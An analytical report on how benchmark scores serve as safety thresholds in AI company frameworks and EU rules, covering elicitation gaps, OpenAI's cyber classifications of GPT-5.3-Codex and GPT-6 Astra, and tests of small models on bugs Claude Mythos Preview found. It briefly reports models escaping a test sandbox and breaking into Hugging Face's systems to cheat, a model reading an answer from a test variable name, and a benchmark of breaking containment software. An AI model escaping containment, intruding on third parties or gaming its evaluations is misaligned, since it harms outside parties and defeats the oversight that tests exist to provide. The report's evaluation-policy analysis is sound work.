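# Benchmark-based capability thresholds when scaffolding or cheaper models reach the same scores

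## How a benchmark score becomes a safety threshold

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI developer or a regulator requires additional safeguards for a model. Most of these thresholds come from frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies that set out in advance which abilities would be dangerous and what the company will do once a model has them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies published after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. It describes their logic as "if-then", meaning that if a measurable sign of risk reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a matching level. California's SB-53 now requires large developers to publish such a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it.

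The measurable sign is often a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. An indicator benchmark is one whose score people use as evidence that a model has, or has not, crossed a capability threshold. Scores suit this purpose because they are cheap to produce and easy to compare. But a score depends on the software, time and money that testers give the model as well as on the model itself, so a weaker model with better software can get the same score as a stronger one. It is therefore unclear how the score relates to danger, and whether a developer who restricts the stronger model withholds anything that people cannot get elsewhere.

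### From threat to safeguard

Setting a safety threshold starts with a threat scenario, in which developers and outside specialists describe who might do harm with a model and how. For example, a person with no training in biology might try to make and release a pathogen with its help. Developers can't test for scenarios that nobody has thought of. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a language model that has also learned from genomic data and might spot biological threats that humans miss.

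Next the specialists name a capability that would bring the scenario within reach. They look for a bottleneck, something that stops most would-be attackers today, such as hands-on laboratory skill, but they can pick the wrong one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's report on testing practice, mentions devising new biological threats as an agreed bottleneck, and adds that a model that fails a test of it may still help an attacker in untested ways. Two models with complementary strengths might also get past bottlenecks together that would stop either alone.

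Evaluators cannot test weapon-building directly, so they use proxy tasks. In biology, these may be questions about troubleshooting a virology experiment. In cybersecurity, they are often "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) rates these exercises as more realistic than security riddles, though the Frontier Model Forum cautions that they still cover only limited aspects of real attacks. Evaluators also tend to favour tasks that a computer can mark. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes how validity erodes through chains of proxies, and found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed rely on isolated single-turn exchanges.

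Testers then run the model on the benchmark under one protocol, meaning all the choices that fix how the test runs: which items to include, how to phrase the prompts, how to query the model, how many attempts to allow, and how to score the outputs. This definition follows *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Choices that seem minor can change the score considerably. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax of a 23-point difference on one benchmark between two ways of connecting to the same model.

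The last step is to decide which score is high enough to require safeguards, which the Frontier Model Forum calls one of the most challenging parts of the work. A common solution is to use human expert performance as the threshold, on the assumption that a novice whose results with the model stay well below expert level does not pose a serious risk. Chance can also affect whether a model reaches the threshold. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling settings for one model on GPQA-Diamond, a science test of 198 questions, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that was not statistically significant, so the model could have landed on either side of a 77% threshold by luck.

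A developer can apply stricter safeguards without proof that a model is dangerous. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on biology evaluations and could not rule out that the model gave enough help with biological weapons to require stricter safeguards under the company's policy. Anthropic released the model with those safeguards (*System card*, 2025).

The threshold in that case was a level of help to an attacker, and most thresholds have this form. Developers word them in terms of harm, for example as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. The wording is often vaguer. Stelling and colleagues found that companies use terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached, and that no company reached 25% of the available marks for defining its risk tolerance. When a model scores 50%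 on a benchmark, people therefore still have to judge whether the score is good evidence that the model could do what the threshold describes. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that benchmark results are inferences, though people often present them as direct measurements, and that each inference presupposes some theory of what it means to be capable at a task.

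### What the score is evidence for

In psychology, the validity of a test score is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of it for a particular use. Validity therefore depends on the claim as well as the test. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This result is decent evidence that the model can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but poor evidence that it has reached human-level mathematical reasoning, because that claim goes much further beyond what the test measured. Inferring from a set of prepared hacking exercises that a model could enable a severe attack also goes far beyond what was tested, and the inference can fail at three separate points.

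One question is whether the test measures the ability at all, which is called construct validity. A model may have met the questions in training, so its score partly reflects memory. It may also cheat, by searching for the answers online or disabling the part of the test that would fail it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts an extreme case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models in a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. A score from such a run would be poor evidence that a model can solve the set exercises, although the break-in itself would be far better evidence of cyber capability than any score. Milder problems are common. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic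 review of 445 conference articles, warns that weak links between tasks and what they are meant to measure can lead to policy that lacks robust evidence.

A benchmark that measures an ability perfectly may still lack predictive validity, which here means predicting whether the ability leads to harm. CSIS gives the example of a model that can explain uranium enrichment. Someone who reads even a flawless explanation still has no centrifuges or fissile material. Cyberattackers face far fewer obstacles because they do all their work on computers. The same score relative to human experts can therefore indicate quite different levels of risk in the two fields.

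The third weak point is the protocol. A score may lack external validity, meaning that it may not hold under a different set of tools and instructions. For thresholds, the other setting of interest is the attacker's, and attackers don't have to follow the evaluator's protocol. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises evaluators to state the protocol and the intended decision before they treat a difference in scores as a difference in ability. But in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance released for comment in January 2026, the US standards institute NIST wrote that consistent practices to support validity are "only beginning to emerge".

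### Elicitation, and a small invented example

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists some methods: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several candidate answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. Another method is fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected examples. These methods do not require a new model, but their gains can be comparable to those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation.

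Much of the work goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. A scaffold lets a model run a program, read the error message and try again, instead of just reading a question and writing an answer. The token budget limits how long the model can continue. It is the total amount of text, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words), that the model may read and write in one attempt at a task. The usefulness of repeated attempts depends on a checker, a procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate answer, because without one the user has no quick way to tell which answer is right. A checker may be a unit test, which runs a piece of code to see whether it behaves correctly, a detector that notices when a program crashes, or a second model.

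Suppose a developer has a new model, A, and a benchmark of hacking tasks. The developer's policy requires safeguards at a score of 50% or more. A scores 30% on its own and 55% in a scaffold with tools. A much cheaper model, B, already available to everyone, scores 50% with the same tools. These numbers are invented, but real scaffolds have moved scores by more than this. Barnett and Thiergart cite a case in which a scaffold raised the share of a set of software flaws that one model exploited from 5% to 71%.

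Whether A needs safeguards now seems to depend on which score the developer records. A fixed protocol for all models does not settle this, because its purpose is to compare models. Epoch AI points out that a standard scaffold is usually enough for such comparisons, but that assessing what the best systems can do requires testing the leading products, which makes the results somewhat less reproducible.

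### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

The 30% result, if the developer relied on it, would be a rule-out evaluation, a test meant to show that a model is too weak to pose a given risk. A rule-in evaluation is meant to show that a model does have the capability. Poor elicitation harms a rule-out evaluation much more than a rule-in evaluation. To see why, let *s* be the recorded score, *T* the threshold, and *g* the elicitation gap, which is how much higher the score would have been with better elicitation. For safety, the score to compare with *T* is *s* + *g*.

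To rule a capability in, the developer needs *s* ≥ *T*. The size of the gap *g* doesn't matter, because *g* is not negative and so *s* + *g* ≥ *T* as well. To rule the capability out, the developer needs *s* + *g* < *T*, but nobody has measured *g*. Model A had *s* = 30 and *T* = 50, a margin of 20 points, but its gap was at least 25, which put *s* + *g* at 55 or more, above the threshold.

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its limit. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes a similar but milder claim, that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

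This may be somewhat too pessimistic about misuse by people. Barnett and Thiergart themselves allow that a rule-out can succeed there if the evaluators are better at elicitation than the attackers, because only what an attacker could draw out of the model matters. The evaluators have some advantage, since a developer can test a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests and can fine-tune it for the capability in question. That is probably enough against an amateur, but it may not be against a state. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) raises the possibility that a government holds a private database of software vulnerabilities, and so has better material for fine-tuning than any evaluator. The advantage also shrinks to almost nothing with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify.

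Elicitation methods also keep improving after a model's release. Partly for this reason, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends a safety buffer, which means the developer sets the score that triggers a review below the real threshold. With a 20-point buffer, model A would have triggered that review at 30%. It is hard to choose the size of the buffer without some idea of *g*, and not knowing *g* was the original problem.

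Rule-in results are also open to doubt. The argument above assumed that the recorded score reflected the model's real ability, but memorised answers or cheating can inflate it. Testers can also inflate it by tuning their prompts on the same items they later report. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises testers to hold back some items, typically 20 to 30%, until tuning is finished.

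### Two ways to be wrong

If the developer tests A alone and waives the safeguards, the first person to put A in a decent scaffold has a dangerous system that scores above the threshold and lacks safeguards. If the developer instead tests A with tools and restricts it, the restriction may burden legitimate users and hardly slow an attacker, because anyone can already reach 50% with B.

The second error concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what is already possible with other available models and tools. An absolute threshold doesn't account for it. To estimate it, evaluators have to compare what a particular attacker could do with A to what the same attacker could do without A, using B and the other models and tools available to them.

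In the example, that comparison rests on a difference of five percentage points. On a benchmark of 200 independent tasks, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about five points, so A's lead over B could easily be chance. The lead could also understate the difference in ability, because two models with nearly equal scores need not solve the same tasks. If only A solves the few hardest tasks, the ones that stop real attackers, then B is less capable than its score suggests.

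B's score also doesn't show that A is safe. If 50% does mark a dangerous level of skill, the natural conclusion is that somebody should have restricted B. A developer who reasons only from marginal risk can always point to the last model released to justify a release, and the next developer can then point to this developer's model. Stelling and colleagues see this danger in several companies' frameworks, which measure risk relative to competitors and so could collectively weaken standards over time.

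## What company frameworks and EU rules say about elicitation and cheaper models

AI companies and the EU have written rules that bear on both of these errors. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. The EU has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which includes a chapter on safety and security. A company can sign the Code to demonstrate that it complies with the EU AI Act, and Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must then give the EU's AI Office a framework of their own. The EU rules therefore work largely through the company policies. For instance, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

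### How the texts define a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines a High and a Critical level for each. A High model significantly increases an existing threat and needs safeguards before release. A Critical model creates an unprecedented threat and needs safeguards during development as well. The framework is concerned with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

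OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it automates complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or if it automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it can produce working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's maintainers don't yet know about) in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The zero-day condition refers to "a tool-augmented model", which makes the scaffold part of the definition, so a low score without tools can't show that a model is below Critical.

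None of these definitions contains a score. OpenAI uses scores in what it calls scalable evaluations, which are automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a result set in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the real threshold. OpenAI checks the automated results with slower "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject.

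Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its 2025 framework pairs them with "early warning" evaluations, which should trigger an alert before a model reaches a critical level. Anthropic has tied its thresholds to AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as the danger grows. Version 3 of its policy, in force since 24 February 2026, was a full rewrite built around published roadmaps and risk reports. Signatories of the July 2025 EU Code must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that the current model has not reached.

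### Elicitation and the lower bound

OpenAI's evaluations aim to approximate everything that the attacker in its threat scenario could get out of a model. The company commits to using the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds. Testing should also match the access that people will have, so if OpenAI planned to release a model's parameters, testers would have to fine-tune it, as attackers could. The EU Code similarly requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the attackers in a given scenario could manage. Google DeepMind makes a looser commitment to seek "appropriate" scaffolding.

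The way a company scores refusals can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of 60 questions about the practical know-how needed to make biological weapons. Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, scored 63%, below the indicative threshold of 80%, but it had refused many questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score was 90%. This is an upper bound only on the effect of refusals. A better scaffold or a longer run could still help the model answer more of the questions it attempts correctly.

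OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release and any agentic system that substantially extends what its models can do. It tests again after a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning. An update or a distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) also triggers new tests if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. These triggers all depend on OpenAI's own actions, so no new test follows automatically if someone outside the company builds a much better scaffold for a model already on sale. OpenAI commits only to monitoring advances in elicitation and reassessing its evaluations "as needed". Signatories of the EU Code choose their own trigger points for lighter tests, and the Code's examples include the computation a model uses when it runs, which would catch some of these cases.

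Because scaffolds keep improving, OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the capability people may later get from a model. It repeats the point in the Astra card, saying that fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out more.

A lower bound can show that a model has a capability, but ruling the capability out requires an assumption about how much the testers missed. A company could add a safety margin or apply the safeguards whenever it can't rule the capability out. OpenAI has no written formula for this. It says it incorporates the uncertainty into its assessments, but when the automated scores stay under their indicative thresholds, it also allows the Safety Advisory Group to conclude that a model is below High and recommend no further action, which in effect treats the lower bound as an upper bound.

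AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes this objection, granting that evaluations give a lower bound but adding that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". This seems right when a company wants to rule out a capability. But a company doesn't need an upper bound if it is willing to apply safeguards on suspicion, as OpenAI did twice in 2026.

### The High level and GPT-5.3-Codex

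OpenAI's models scored 27% on capture-the-flag exercises with GPT-5 and 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a few months later, according to the trade publication TechInformed. OpenAI responded by planning as if each new model might reach the High level. It described GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, as very capable in cybersecurity but still judged it to be below High.

GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026. OpenAI used three tests in the decision: a set of professional-level capture-the-flag exercises; CVE-Bench, in which the model has to exploit real flaws in web applications; and a "cyber range", an emulated network where the model attempts an operation from start to finish. OwnYourAI, a website that summarised the system card, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three.

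Even so, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High, and that it was applying the safeguards because it could not rule this out. Passing every indicator was therefore enough to trigger the safeguards, but in OpenAI's view it did not prove the capability. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was less careful in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), where he called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. If Altman is right, a rival's model that matches GPT-5.3-Codex has a dangerous capability, whereas on the system card's account the match is only a reason for concern about the rival's model too.

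OpenAI used the same three tests again for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but by September it had retired the capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench because models had saturated them, scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish one model from another.

### The Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it classified Astra as Critical.

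Some of the evidence came from new benchmarks, including ExploitBench, in which the model has to turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspected that training data had inflated this result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then broke in through a different one it recalled.

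The company therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra's success rate on it was 31.5%. The drop from 100% doesn't measure memorisation alone, because ExploitBench gives partial credit and counts the best of five attempts, while the newer figure is a rate of complete exploits. During the newer test, Astra also found and used two zero-day flaws that were not part of it.

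OpenAI's experts also ran long trials in which they gave Astra a goal but no ideas of their own. They used Codex, the company's standard coding scaffold, with web access and up to 64 sub-agents. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the defences of the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. In a separate trial it took less than 12 hours to exploit a hardened operating system and gain higher privileges.

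It is debatable whether this meets the written definition of Critical, which requires exploits in "many" hardened systems. These trials covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular, a security company, independently tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI also doesn't specify, in its account of the automated tests, what score would count as Critical. The company seems to have chosen the more cautious interpretation.

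### Cheaper models from the same company

OpenAI's cheaper models have reached the High classification fairly soon after its expensive ones. OpenAI treated an Instant model as High in cybersecurity for the first time in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published three months after GPT-5.3-Codex launched. On 22 September, it released two cheaper relatives of Astra, GPT-6 Sol and the still cheaper GPT-6 Luna, and classified both as High but not Critical. Their scores show how much the apparent gap between models depends on the test.

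| Test | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) | GPT-6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Luna (High) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: exploiting older V8 flaws | 100% | 81.7% | 43.4% |
| ExploitBench, internal version: exploiting recent V8 flaws | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| SEC-bench Pro: finding flaws in JavaScript engines | 85.4% | 66.3% | 34.2% |
| Sandbox Bench: breaking through software of the kind used to contain models | 45.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

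GPT-6 Sol gets about four-fifths of Astra's score on ExploitBench, less than a fifth on the recent flaws, and a tenth on Sandbox Bench, where all but one of the flaws are zero-days. Somebody who saw only the ExploitBench results might conclude that a cheaper model nearly matches the restricted one, but OpenAI believes old training data has inflated those results. The cheaper model falls furthest behind on unfamiliar flaws, which are the ones the definition of Critical is about.

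The ranking also depends on the token budget. At similar output lengths, GPT-6 Sol does about as well as the older GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench Pro, and better on ExploitGym, a large set of exploitation tasks. But the older model can use more tokens, and when it does, it reaches 79.1% on SEC-bench Pro and 30.3% on ExploitGym, against maximums of 66.3% and 22.1% for GPT-6 Sol. That puts GPT-5.6 Sol, a High model, only about six points behind Astra, the Critical one, on SEC-bench Pro. The two are much further apart at breaking out of containment. On Sandbox Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved one of 22 tasks and Astra solved ten.

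In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI requires monitoring of certain training runs and evaluations for all models "of Sol capability or higher". This threshold is defined by comparison with a named model, so OpenAI would have to choose a token budget before it could say whether a new model met it.

OpenAI ruled out a Critical classification for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and poor elicitation can make that kind of decision wrong. Yet for these two models it reports only the automated cyber tests, and nothing like the long expert-supervised trials it gave Astra. Astra therefore got the most thorough elicitation even though its classification depended on elicitation least, since a successful attack proves the capability however good the scaffold was. This choice is reasonable because expert time is scarce and GPT-6 Sol did no better overall than GPT-5.6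 Sol, which OpenAI had already placed below Critical. But that defence holds only if the earlier classification was correct and the new model's elicitation gap is no larger than the old one's.

In biology, OpenAI likewise skipped testing GPT-6 Luna for Critical capability because Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for High. The EU Code permits less testing of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. One condition is that the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks. Cheap models thus get less scrutiny partly because of their benchmark scores, even though the meaning of those scores is in question. Under OpenAI's framework, models that the company distils from a model below High also ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability.

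Some specialised versions of a model keep the same level as the general-purpose version. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber was rated High, like the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, is rated Critical, like Astra. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company released the new model to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November and opened the older one that day to everyone in its access programme for advanced security work.

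### When a rival already has the capability

OpenAI's classifications apply only to its own models. If another company releases an equally capable model without safeguards, OpenAI's safeguards may do little to reduce the danger. The Preparedness Framework deals with this in two places.

One is the definition of a threshold. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, later models from other companies can't raise the threshold. The cyber definition refers to removing "existing bottlenecks" to cyber operations but gives no date, so a developer could argue that a bottleneck no longer exists once another company's model has removed it.

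The other place is a clause on marginal risk, which lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must announce it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

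The clause makes it harder for a benchmark match to justify weaker safeguards, but it leaves two gaps. First, OpenAI does not specify what would count as rigorous confirmation. If a similar score on ExploitBench were enough, GPT-6 Sol would look like a much closer substitute for Astra than it is on recent flaws. Second, the requirement to stay more protective than the rival sets no minimum level of protection. If the rival published an open-weight model with no safeguards, almost any measure would be more protective, and only OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk would prevent a large reduction in its safeguards.

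In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition makes some sense, because when several companies are about to reach the same capability, a pause by one delays the danger only slightly and may leave development to less careful companies. But companies are most likely to be close together when competition is intense, so the condition removes the commitment when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

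A policy of this kind also requires somebody to measure the lead. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was six percentage points on SEC-bench Pro and 41 on Sandbox Bench, but the same company made both models and has full access to them. Anthropic would have to compare its own model with a rival's that it can test only from outside, and perhaps with one that the rival hasn't released.

### Counting training computation instead

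The EU AI Act avoids these measurement problems at its first step. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so falls under the rules on systemic risk, if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A company can estimate this number before training ends, without eliciting the model's capabilities.

But the EU's threshold measures the computation used to train a model, and scaffolds are added after training. Better prompting, tools and other enhancements can bring gains comparable to those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. With a fivefold gain, a model that took 2 × 10^24 operations to train could perform like one at the EU's threshold. With a twentyfold gain, 5 × 10^23 operations would be enough. A capable system can therefore fall far below the threshold, although these equivalences hold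 only for the tasks on which researchers measured the gains and don't show that a small model in a good scaffold matches a large one in general.

More efficient training methods have the same effect. They let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, so a fixed compute threshold covers fewer of the models that have it. Distillation can also keep a capable model below the threshold, because the smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs without repeating its training. OpenAI gave a related reason for revising its framework in 2025, writing that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm".

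The Act partly addresses this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, and benchmark results are among the criteria it may consider. This helps with cheaper models, but evaluators must again decide which scaffold and token budget to use. A count of training operations is probably most useful for deciding which developers must run serious tests, since it is hard to manipulate and available early. It can't replace those tests, and a model below the threshold isn't necessarily safe.

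### How much to leave to judgement

Under all of these texts, people still make important decisions. OpenAI says test scores inform a classification, which must also reflect "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence about how good the tests are. The Astra card has good examples of why this judgment is needed. A mechanical rule would have had to accept the 100% on ExploitBench at face value. In a biology test, models had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions worked out that there was only one, because a variable in the test software had "single_true" in its name. If safeguards had been tied to this score, they would have depended partly on whether the model had read that name.

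Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once every new model passes them. If OpenAI had written its capture-the-flag set into the definition of High, the rule would have become useless at that point. Stelling and colleagues criticize the frameworks overall but accept that leaving room for discretion may be pragmatic while the science is so uncertain.

They object that outsiders can't predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its word. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for actions as serious as pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened between versions without clear justification. On their 65 criteria, the twelve companies scored between 8% and 34%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have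 scored 54%, so technical uncertainty doesn't explain all of the vagueness.

Both sides can cite OpenAI's handling of Astra. The company's April 2025 framework called for a halt to further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted its largest run on 28 August. It announced a revision of the framework on 18 August, eleven days after finding that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the framework dates back to 2023. The September system card still used the framework's existing definitions. In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier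 AI risk*, which arranges its safeguards by stage, from containment during research to protection against misuse after release.

In OpenAI's defense, it made a considerable sacrifice by delaying its most important product and strengthening its security. A rigid rule might have produced a worse result if it had encouraged the company to avoid the Critical label. But OpenAI decided for itself, partway through the process, which safeguards were enough to resume.

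OpenAI's new biology tests are a smaller example of how a threshold can move. The company replaced two of its three tests for Critical capability with three new ones, and set preliminary thresholds for them using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It published these thresholds in the same document as Astra's scores, which all fell below them. OpenAI may well have set the thresholds first, as its framework requires, but outsiders cannot check this.

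The burden of proof can also shift between models. OpenAI placed GPT-5.3-Codex under High safeguards, and began to treat Astra as potentially Critical, because it could not rule out the relevant capability. For GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the Safety Advisory Group decided it had enough evidence to recommend treating both as below Critical. The evidence may have justified this, given how far the two models trailed Astra on recent flaws. But the framework has no rule for how strong such evidence must be, and OpenAI itself described the scores behind it as lower bounds.

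## Small open models tested on the bugs Claude Mythos Preview found

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to a group of partners who maintain important software, for defensive work. In the system card, Anthropic attributes this decision largely to the model's skill in cybersecurity, and says in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. The restriction therefore rested on a judgement about marginal risk, that Mythos could do something dangerous that available models couldn't, and not on a threshold score. By 9 April, the security company AISLE had published a reply reporting that small, cheap models could spot some of the same flaws.

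### What Anthropic claimed

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos can find and exploit zero-day flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directs it to. Their scaffold was fairly simple. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked Mythos, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, to find a vulnerability. Before the search, Mythos rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Many copies then searched one file each, starting with the most promising, and a final copy reviewed the reports and threw out the trivial ones.

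The copies could also run the program to check whether suspected bugs were real. The team had a very good checker for memory errors, AddressSanitizer, which detects when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't.

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so most of the money went toward searching without knowing where to look.

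Anthropic also claimed a large advance in writing exploits. On flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos produced a working exploit 181 times, while its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, did so only twice. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that the test used 250 trials on 50 flaws, with each trial starting from a crash that somebody had already found and the browser's sandbox removed. The result is therefore weaker evidence about attacks on a real browser than it seems, though the gap between the two models is still very large.

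### AISLE's test

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, argues that Anthropic's announcement treated several different tasks as one. He divides vulnerability work into stages, and a model can be good at one stage and poor at the next. The first stages are searching a codebase for the parts worth examining, detecting what is wrong with a given part, and triaging the results, which means separating real flaws from false ones and judging how serious they are. The last stage is writing a repair or, for an attacker, an exploit.

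Fort's main experiment tested detection. He gave eight models the function that contained Anthropic's showcase flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. He told them what the function does and that one of its length values comes from the network, then asked them to assess its security. Each model got a single request and no tools.

All eight models flagged the flaw, a common type in which a program copies incoming data into a fixed-size space without checking that it fits. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, is an open-weight model that uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

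The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder, because it depends on how comparisons between very large numbers can go wrong. GPT-OSS-120b explained it fully and suggested essentially the right fix. Kimi K2, also open-weight, explained most of it. The other six models did worse, and one of them, Qwen3 32B, called the code robust. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review by a writer with a background in penetration testing, points out that the prompt told the models to consider how the comparisons behave when numbers wrap around, which is a large part of the answer.

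Fort also used an exercise he first ran in May 2025, a short Java program that looks vulnerable but isn't. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1 correctly classified it as safe, while most of the Anthropic and OpenAI models he tried did not. Claude Opus 4.6 now passes it. Because the ranking of models changed from task to task, Fort calls the frontier "jagged" and says there is no stable best model for cybersecurity.

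Fort concludes from this that the system around a model matters more than the model. If a scaffold can cut a codebase into suitable pieces, a cheap model can read all of them, whereas someone running an expensive model has to choose where to look. AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells such a system and can run it on many models, while Anthropic had an interest in the opposite conclusion. Fort published his transcripts so others could check them, and he acknowledged that his experiments "are not end-to-end autonomous repo-scale discovery tests". People who cited the result as proof that Mythos was nothing special often left out this limitation.

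### False alarms on repaired code

A model that flags every function it sees will catch every flaw, so Fort's eight out of eight result means little without a test on safe code. When a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, the model still reported a vulnerability.

Fort then ran six models three times each on both the flawed and the repaired code. They caught the real flaw in all 18 runs. On the repaired code they raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 runs, mostly by arguing that an attacker could get past the new check with a negative number, though the value can't be negative. Three of the models, including GPT-OSS-20b, were wrong in every run on the repaired code.

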